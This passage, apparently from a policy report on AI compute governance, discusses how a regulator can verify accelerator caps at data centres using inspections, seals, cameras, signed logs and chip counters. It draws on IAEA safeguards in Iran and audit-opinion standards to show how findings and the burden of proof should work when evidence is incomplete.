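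Random dates can be predictable too. If the operator knows that the regulator makes exactly 12 visits a quarter, it is safe from inspection for the rest of the quarter after the twelfth. If the regulator visits on one random day each calendar week, the operator is safe from the end of that visit until the following Monday. A daily lottery avoids both problems because past visits don't help the operator predict the next one. If each day has an independent 12 in 92 chance of an inspection, the regulator makes 12 visits a quarter on average and catches a seven-day excess about 62 per cent of the time.

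Shavit proposes that chips save traces of their training runs at random times, with a very small chance of a save at every clock cycle. If the saves followed a fixed schedule, the operator could swap in a harmless model just before each one. Carpent and colleagues likewise propose measuring a device at irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key. Their scheme allows a minimum interval, so malware that noticed one measurement could count on at least that much time before the next. A regulator that adopted the scheme should make the minimum very short.

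Unpredictable dates help little if the operator gets enough warning. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that malware can erase itself as soon as it detects an incoming request, even if it did not know the schedule. In a data centre, the warning might be a letter or a call from the gatehouse. If technicians need 15 minutes to remove a server, they can remove 25 in just over six hours, so 24 hours' notice would reduce *q* to almost nothing. Inspectors should arrive without notice and stop all movement through the exits before searching.

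Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors combine random or short-notice visits with scheduled ones. The same mix makes sense for a site cap. Scheduled visits suit long jobs that need the operator's help, such as replacing seals, and the threat of an unannounced visit helps deter violations on the days between them.

### What can cover the days between visits

Inspectors are much more likely to detect an excess if it leaves evidence behind. Suppose a camera at Site A's loading bay keeps its footage for 30 days, and inspectors review the footage on each visit. They can then discover a seven-day excess on any of 37 days, provided it ends at least 30 days before the quarter does. If the footage always reveals the extra servers, inspectors need six visits instead of 38 for a 95 per cent chance of discovering the excess. If the evidence lasted until the end of the quarter, a single visit on the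 last day would be enough.

Nuclear inspectors rely on this effect. The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for unbroken evidence that an item is still as inspectors left it. Containment, such as a sealed container, prevents anyone from reaching or moving the item unnoticed, and surveillance, such as a camera, records what happens around it. The agency uses both mainly to cover periods when no inspector is present and to avoid remeasuring everything.

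#### Seals

Intact seals on the 1,000 declared servers would show that none of them had been opened or moved. That supports the claim that they stayed at Site A, but it doesn't show whether the operator added others. To detect additions, inspectors should also seal the empty racks, unused rooms and spare power outlets where extra servers could go. If Site A had 1,000 empty positions in racks of four, 250 seals on rack doors would cover them. The regulator could leave 24 positions unsealed for the operator's convenience, since the site could add that many servers without exceeding the cap.

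This is a lot of seals for one site. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, when the agency had more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards, an average of about 21 each. Sealing whole rooms would reduce the number.

A passive seal, such as a wire with a unique mark, shows that someone opened the door but not when. If inspectors last saw it intact on 1 July and find it broken on 30 September, they can't confirm what the rack held between those dates. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing, so the unverified time may be only the 40 minutes during which the door was open. Active seals seem worth the extra cost when inspectors need to verify a claim about a whole period. Inspectors must also examine the enclosure and how the seal is attached, since an intact seal doesn't show that a rack stayed closed if its back panel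 can be removed.

#### Cameras

A camera at the loading bay would reveal a delivery that the operator had not reported, but it would not show what was in the crates. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings for such continuous monitoring, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq watched missile-engine test stands remotely. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera within view of another, so that anyone who covers or moves one appears on the second. They also suggest a system from nuclear verification that pairs cameras with laser scanners, so that an operator faking the video would have to fake the laser readings at the same time.

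Suitable equipment is not quite available to buy. Avellar and Grunewald report that the IAEA's cameras are not for sale. They found a commercial model with a hardware certificate that identifies the camera, but could not confirm that it adds the time and place to its footage.

When a camera fails, the regulator can no longer tell what passes it, so the best protection is to learn of the failure quickly. IAEA equipment regularly transmits data about its own condition. If a camera at Site A did this every minute, the regulator could send someone the same day.

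#### Signed and ordered logs

The operator can number and sign the entries in its log of arrivals, departures and repairs and link them by hashes, as with its quarterly lists. Deleting or altering an entry then breaks the chain. Because the operator holds the signing key, it could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should send the regulator the latest hash every day. These hashes total less than 3 kilobytes a quarter. The regulator can then detect later changes to the log, but not a delivery that nobody entered. If the chain breaks, the regulator loses only the entries between the last good hash and the next one.

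Shavit suggests a stricter version for chips. The chip signs each record, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt. An operator could not lose a record and keep using the chip, but it would probably object to its accelerators stopping whenever the connection failed.

For the cluster cap, a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed, placed at the edge of each cluster, would record traffic in order. The record would show any day on which the two clusters exchanged large amounts of data.

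#### Counters on the devices

A counter on a chip could record how many operations the chip has performed. Suppose the operator's records show that an H100 was switched off for repair from 3 to 10 September, but its counter rose by 3 × 10²⁰ operations in that week. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about that many operations in seven days, so the chip was in use somewhere. The counter would reveal this even if the chip had passed every challenge before and after that week.

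*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such metering the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. It recommends repurposing existing counters for near-term domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and using a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure where more assurance is needed. Counters can only supplement other checks on a chip cap, because the regulator can read them only on accelerators it knows about. If someone resets a counter, the regulator loses the history since the last reading.

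#### Movement notices

A notice reveals only a movement that the operator chose to report, so it is mainly useful for explaining what other instruments detect. The IAEA has systems that automatically match the events an operator declares with those that the agency's own equipment registers. At Site A, software could look for a matching notice whenever a camera recorded a crate or someone opened an active seal. Inspectors would need to visit if an event or a notice had no match.

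The regulator can also check notices against documents that other companies hold. Avellar and Grunewald list carriers' tracking data, waybills and warehouse receiving logs, and warn that documents can be forged. They add that American export rules require only data centres with a special authorisation to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A missing notice usually matters little, since the sender and the recipient should both have records from which to reconstruct the movement.

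#### Continuous power records

Fleet Intelligence lets users graph past power consumption and downtime. A server has to lose power before it leaves the building, so a declared server that was absent for a day should have a gap in its record. These figures come from the operator's own machine, so the regulator would want a sealed meter on each circuit to confirm them.

Power records could also reveal additions. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing actual with expected consumption, and a continuous record would also show when each change happened. If 25 extra servers started up at Site A, the load would jump by about 250 kW, and the regulator could ask what happened at that hour. But ordinary jobs on the declared servers cause larger jumps when they start or stop, so the method works best on circuits where the load should be steady. Baker and colleagues class such sensors among technologies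 that nobody has fully built or tested against cheating. A gap in the power record matters most if the other instruments failed at the same time.

The meters, the cameras and the network are quite likely to fail together, because a power cut could stop them all. The IAEA normally applies two measures where material is difficult to verify again. Site A's regulator should choose pairs of measures with different weaknesses, such as mains-powered cameras and battery-powered seals.

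These instruments also have to be in the right places. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early safeguards concentrated on checking facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. If Site A had a back gate missing from the plan, even a perfect record from the loading bay would not show chips moved through that gate.

### What a broken record costs

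A gap in inspections can leave inspectors unable to account for material, as happened in Iran. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran then cut off their access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. In November 2026, the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Its director general wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

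The earlier inspections, however frequent, could not make up for the missing months, and neither could satellite images. Associated Press reports that the images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material, but that the agency could not confirm the purpose of activities near the bombed sites without going in. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that confidence in an inventory declines the longer inspectors cannot follow the material.

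In one respect, a gap in the record is worse for a cap on accelerators than for a declared stock of nuclear material. If inspectors returned to Iran and found all 440.9 kg, they would have good evidence that nobody had diverted the declared stock. Finding 8,000 accelerators at Site A after a gap would show that the site complied on that day, but not the highest number it had held during the gap, because extra machines could have come and gone.

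If the loading-bay camera fails at 10 p.m. on 3 August and works again at 6 a.m. on 5 August, the regulator must rely on its other instruments for the missing 32 hours, even if inspectors search the site on 5 August and find no undeclared servers. Intact seals on the empty racks would show that nobody had installed extra servers there, and steady power readings on the storeroom's circuits would suggest that none were running in it. Neither would rule out 25 servers in crates, which also count toward the cap. In an accurate report, the regulator would say that it had continuous evidence for the quarter except for those 32 hours, and would describe what it knew about them.

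Most broken seals will have innocent causes. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, Site A would replace about nine accelerators a quarter, and each repair would break a seal. The IAEA states that an anomaly in its seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and it resolves the anomaly by verifying the material again. Rechecking one server at Site A takes about ten minutes. If someone learned to open and close that type of seal without a trace, inspectors would have to recheck all 1,000 servers, which would take 167 hours, and stop relying on every earlier result that depended on those seals. The IAEA therefore has its equipment tested for such weaknesses before authorising its use.

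### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim about Site A | Evidence it needs | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| These 8,000 devices answered on 1 July | Valid signatures on nonces that the verifier issued that day | All of the evidence, if the keys are secure |
| They were at Site A on 1 July | Challenges beside the racks, with outside networks disconnected | Identity, but not position |
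| Their firmware did not change between 1 July and 30 September | A protected record of the last change in each device | The state at each check; the history only if the device records it |
| They stayed at Site A all quarter | A check at the racks on 1 July and unbroken seals on servers and racks until 30 September | Evidence that they were working at each check |
| No more than 8,192 accelerators were present on 1 July | A search of the whole site, including storerooms, while nothing moves in or out | A minimum number |
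| An excess of a week or more would probably have come to light | About 40 unannounced searches in the quarter, or fewer if cameras and seals preserve the evidence | Nothing, if the extra accelerators are undeclared |
| No cluster ever exceeded 4,096 accelerators | A check of the cabling, sealed ports and an unbroken traffic record at the edge of each cluster | Identities of the declared accelerators, but not their connections |
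| The site cap was never exceeded | A full search on 1 July, unbroken records at every entrance for 92 days, matching movement notices and a full search on 30 September | A minimum number at each check |

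## What the regulator may conclude and do when evidence falls short

Few operators will have a full search at the start and end of a quarter and unbroken records at every entrance in between. The regulator will usually have good evidence for some days and poor evidence for others. If it can only pass or fail the whole quarter, it has to treat missing evidence as either compliance or breach, and either choice can be wrong.

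### Four findings

Four findings avoid this problem. Each applies to one claim about one period.

| Finding | When the regulator makes it | Example at Site A |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence covers the whole claim and would probably have exposed a breach | The site was within its cap on 1 July, when inspectors searched all of it |
| Supported in part | The evidence covers some of the dates, rooms or devices, and the regulator can name the rest | The site was within its cap all quarter, but the records cover only two months |
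| Not established | The evidence is too thin to judge the claim either way | The site was within its cap all quarter, but nobody searched it |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence shows that the claim is false | The site was within its cap on 1 July, but inspectors counted 8,200 accelerators |

One fact can lead to different findings on different claims. A single undeclared server at Site A contradicts the claim that the list is complete, but not the claim that the site is within its cap.

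A finding of "not established" means that the regulator's evidence does not show whether the site complied. A file of daily passes looks the same whether or not the site ran extra servers for a week. The regulator would wrongly clear some operators if it always read such a file as compliance, and wrongly condemn others if it always read it as breach.

In a June 2025 resolution on Iran, the IAEA's board of governors treated non-compliance and the inability to verify as separate findings. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material was non-compliance, and that the agency was "not able to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the non-compliance. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution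 reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that this breach concerned unexplained uranium traces, and that the dispute over access to bombed sites came later.

### What audit opinions offer as a model

Auditors of company accounts already grade their conclusions in a similar way under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion asks whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and then whether the problem is "pervasive", for instance because it could affect a large part of the accounts.

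| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, much as the regulator does when it supports a claim in part. An adverse opinion means the auditor rejects the accounts, which resembles the finding "contradicted". A disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion, which corresponds to "not established".

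The standard's rules on wording would suit the regulator too. An auditor writes "except for the effects of" the problem when the error is known, and "except for the possible effects" when evidence is missing. Under the standard, "subject to" is too weak. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must explain why the evidence is missing and still report any other serious problem. That auditor must normally leave out the section on key audit matters, because such detail could make the accounts look more credible than they are. For the same reason, a regulator that has not searched Site A should not open its report by citing 736,000 successful attestations.

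An auditor can also disclaim an opinion on a company's results for the year while giving a clean opinion on its financial position at the year's end. This can happen when the auditor was appointed too late to watch the opening stock count. A regulator can likewise accept a chip count for 31 December and make no finding on the quarter before it.

The comparison with financial auditing fails in several ways. Auditors may pass over small errors, but even one accelerator over the cap, 8,193 at Site A, is a breach. Accounts are also easier to reconstruct, because goods bought and sold during the year leave traces in purchase, sales and cash records, but 25 servers that another company lent Site A for a week might not be recorded in the operator's books at all. Finally, the regulator cannot resign when management obstructs it, as an auditor often can.

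The IAASB forbids auditors to give a clean opinion on a single item in the same report that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole. This auditing rule would do harm here because Site A's cap applies to each day separately, so a sound finding for October remains sound even if the regulator knows nothing about December.

### The finding for Site A's fourth quarter

Suppose the regulator's file for 1 October to 31 December contains this evidence:

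- All 8,000 declared accelerators answered a fresh challenge every day, except for 16 in two broken servers that stayed silent from 9 to 20 November.
- On 12 November, inspectors arrived unannounced, opened every room, saw the 16 silent accelerators and checked 115 random server positions. They found no undeclared accelerators.
- Cameras covered every entrance from 1 October to 2 December and from 12 to 31 December. They recorded 14 crates, all of which match movement notices and carriers' documents. A failed recorder lost the nine days from 3 to 11 December.

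The operator writes:

> Attestation confirms that Site A complied with its accelerator limits throughout the fourth quarter.

Attestation cannot confirm this, because it gives only a minimum number. "Limits" includes the cluster cap, although the file contains nothing about cables or traffic, and "throughout" includes the days without footage. The evidence allows the regulator to write:

> The evidence supports the claim that Site A held no more than 8,192 accelerators from 1 October to 2 December. That evidence is a search on 12 November, which had about a 95 per cent chance of exposing an excess, and camera records from every entrance. The regulator relied on carriers' documents for the contents of 14 crates. The claim is not established for 3 to 31 December, because the cameras recorded nothing from 3 to 11 December and nobody has searched the site since. Of the 8,000 declared accelerators,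 7,984 answered a challenge every day, and the other 16 did so every day except 9 to 20 November. This finding does not cover the cluster limit.

Because nine days of camera footage were lost, the regulator's finding cannot cover 29 days. The count of 12 November applies from 1 October to 2 December, since the cameras would have recorded any extra servers coming or going. It does not apply after that, because servers that arrived on 5 December could still have been there on 31 December, even though the cameras recorded nothing entering after the 11th.

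The regulator could list the date on which it last checked each claim. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) has such a table. It gives 10 June 2025 for the Fordow enrichment plant but February 2021 for centrifuge manufacturing, so readers can see which knowledge is old. The agency also separates estimates from measurements. It estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. For Site A, the regulator could similarly report how many chips were declared, how many answered a challenge and how many inspectors saw.

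### What the IAEA could reconstruct in Iran

The IAEA's experience with Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shows how a gap in evidence becomes harder to repair. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency used cameras to monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal. It let the cameras keep running, but the recordings stayed under seal in Iran. The agency hoped to examine them later.

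An incident at the Karaj workshop in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Replacement cameras arrived only in December, and the IAEA could not be certain that Iran had made no parts there in the meantime. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) concluded that inspectors could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about two of the parts, rotor tubes and bellows. They could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with all their other information.

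That month, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed all 27 cameras it had installed for the deal. It said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back within three to four weeks, but they were not. By September, after more than 12 weeks without the cameras, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming the centrifuge inventory, even if Iran handed over every record and the sealed recordings proved complete and accurate.

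In November 2022 the IAEA reported that it could in time set a new baseline, a starting count for later checks. This would take a long time and leave some uncertainty, which would grow with further delay. The IAEA would still not be able to rule out that Iran's activity during the gap had been very different from what inspectors had seen before. In May 2025, after more than four years without this monitoring, the IAEA (2025) wrote that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges. None of these reports concluded from the gap that Iran had built secret centrifuges.

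A regulator should therefore decide, before any camera fails, how long a gap in monitoring it can accept without a new search. The IAEA (2025) relied on such a limit when it told Iran that the monthly check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

The current inventory is much easier to re-establish at Site A than in Iran. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so no outside supplier can say how many exist, and they could be anywhere in the country. For Site A, the regulator can consult manufacturers' sales records, and inspectors with a legal right of entry can search the whole site in days.

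Past inventories may be harder to reconstruct for chips than for centrifuges, because a site can move extra accelerators out before anyone looks. A centrifuge that Iran made during the gap in monitoring is evidence of undeclared production wherever inspectors find it, but an accelerator that has returned to another site may be legal there.

### The order of responses

At Site A, the regulator can respond to the missing footage in six steps, stopping when the evidence is good enough.

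1. It narrows the claim to what the evidence supports, as in the wording above. This costs nothing and prevents others from relying on the operator's sentence.
2. It asks for existing records from 3 to 11 December, such as gatehouse logs, waybills, seal logs and power readings. Records from the time are better evidence than an explanation written in January, and those that other companies hold are better than the operator's own.
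3. It inspects again and sets a new baseline. Suppose a search on 8 January finds no undeclared accelerators and the cameras have run without a break since 12 December. Any extra servers would have had to leave in view of the cameras, so the new count also covers 12 to 31 December. The quarter now has 83 supported days, and only the nine days without footage remain.
4. It tightens future monitoring, for instance by requiring a second recorder with its own power supply and adding four unannounced searches over the next two quarters. At 19 hours each, the searches would take 76 hours.
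5. It restricts operation. It could forbid deliveries unless an inspector is present or, in a serious case, order the operator to switch accelerators off. If an hour of one accelerator's time is worth $2, stopping all 8,000 costs $384,000 a day, so this step makes sense only if the operator refuses a search or the gaps keep recurring. The restriction should end once inspectors have a new count.
6. It penalises the operator, if it can prove a breach of the cap or of another duty.

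The second step may be enough. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who cannot carry out one procedure does not have to qualify the opinion if another provides the evidence. If battery-powered seals on every entrance showed that no door had opened from 3 to 11 December, the regulator could accept the whole quarter without waiting for a search.

The steps run from easy and reversible to burdensome and lasting, but a regulator should be free to skip some of them. If a technician reports an undeclared cluster that is running now, inspectors should visit the same day, because asking the operator for records first would give it time to remove the machines.

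### Honest gaps, lost evidence and false statements

The reason evidence is missing should affect the regulator's response but not its finding, as in auditing. The IAASB standard distinguishes between evidence that is missing because of circumstances beyond the company's control, because of the timing of the auditor's work, and because management obstructed the auditor, for example by refusing to let the auditor watch the stock count. All three can lead to the same opinion, because the auditor lacks the same knowledge in each case. Obstruction may also change the auditor's view of the risk of fraud.

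Responsibility for the recent gap in Iran is mixed. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety after the attacks of June 2025, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In February 2026, according to the IAEA, Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Even if Iran was right, the agency still lacked the evidence to conclude that the material was in place.

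The missing nine days at Site A could have three quite different explanations:

| | What happened | What the regulator must prove | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gap | The recorder failed, and the operator reported it within an hour and replaced it as soon as it could | Nothing | A narrower finding and a new search |
| Breach of the duty to keep evidence | The operator ignored repeated fault warnings, or deleted footage that it had to keep | The duty, and the failure to meet it | A fine, whether or not the site exceeded its cap |
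| Knowingly false certification | A manager who knew of the gap signed a statement that the cameras had run all quarter | What the manager knew when signing | A larger fine, and personal liability for the manager |

If the manager lied about the cameras, the certification is false even if the site never exceeded its cap. It is hard to prove what a manager knew, so the quarterly form should ask the operator to list every known interruption. A manager who received the fault reports but listed no interruptions will find it difficult to claim a misunderstanding.

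The fine for destroying evidence has to be high enough that destruction never saves the operator money. Suppose the footage shows 25 extra servers arriving, the fine for exceeding the cap is $25 million, and the operator thinks inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing them. Keeping the footage costs the operator $12.5 million on average. If the fine for missing footage is only $1 million, deleting it saves $11.5 million. The rule could set the same $25 million fine for deliberate destruction, or let the regulator presume a breach once it has proved intent. Presuming a breach after every gap would be too harsh, since an operator with a failed disk would have to prove its innocence without the footage.

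### Who has to prove what

When an operator's claims are not established, the burden of proof determines whether the regulator may penalise the operator. The regulator may do so for lack of evidence if the operator must show compliance, but not if the regulator must show a breach.

An invented example shows what each rule costs. Suppose the regulator receives 1,000 quarterly reports, 50 of them from sites that exceeded their caps, and makes these findings (leaving aside claims supported in part):

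| Finding | Sites that complied | Sites that exceeded the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 855 | 10 |
| Not established | 95 | 30 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **950** | **50** |

If operators must show compliance, the regulator penalises all 135 whose claims are either contradicted or not established. It catches 40 breaches and misses 10, but it also penalises 95 compliant operators. If the regulator must show breach, it penalises only the 10 operators whose claims it has contradicted. It then penalises no compliant operators, but it misses 40 breaches.

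Putting the burden on operators therefore catches 30 more breaches but also produces 95 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed breach does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrongful penalty (95 ÷ 30). That threshold is much higher when cheating is rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 sites exceeded their caps and the percentages stayed the same, the rule would catch 3 more breaches and produce about 100 more false alarms, so a missed breach would have to be about 33 times as harmful.

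The best argument for putting the burden of proof on operators is that they control the evidence. An operator knows what arrived at its loading bay, and it can buy a second recorder for far less than the regulator would spend reconstructing nine days of missing records. If the regulator must prove a breach, an operator gains from keeping poor records. This argument is strongest where one missed breach could do great harm.

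One objection to this is that the operator would have to prove it has no hidden accelerators. No search is perfect, so a regulator could always ask for more evidence, and a hostile one could use this to penalise any company it disliked. Small operators would suffer most, because they can least afford duplicate equipment. A penalty also marks the operator as a wrongdoer, yet in the example 95 of the 125 operators with unestablished claims, or 76 per cent, had complied.

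The burden of proof can differ by consequence. The rule could require the operator to show compliance to get a finding of "supported" and avoid extra searches or restrictions, but require the regulator to show a breach before imposing a fine. Auditing and IAEA safeguards take a similar approach. An auditor needs sufficient evidence for an adverse opinion as well as for a clean one. The IAEA says it cannot give assurance about Iran's programme until Iran helps to resolve the open questions, but its board cited specific failures when it found non-compliance.

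In the example, under a split burden, inspectors would go to the 125 sites whose claims are not established. Suppose that by searching the sites and requesting records, they clear 80 of the 95 compliant sites and expose 15 of the 30 breaches.

| Rule | Compliant operators penalised | Breaches penalised | Breaches not penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator must show compliance | 95 | 40 | 10 |
| Regulator must show breach | 0 | 10 | 40 |
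| Split burden, with new searches | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Under the split burden, another 30 operators, half of them compliant, would face closer monitoring or temporary restrictions because their claims would still be unproven. The searches would take about 2,375 hours, roughly the work of four or five inspectors for a quarter. That seems reasonable, since it would avoid 95 wrongful penalties and catch more than twice as many breaches as the regulator could prove from its original files.

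Changing the burden of proof would not help the regulator catch the 10 sites that exceeded their caps but received a finding of "supported". The regulator needs to conduct more searches or get inspectors into rooms they missed the first time.
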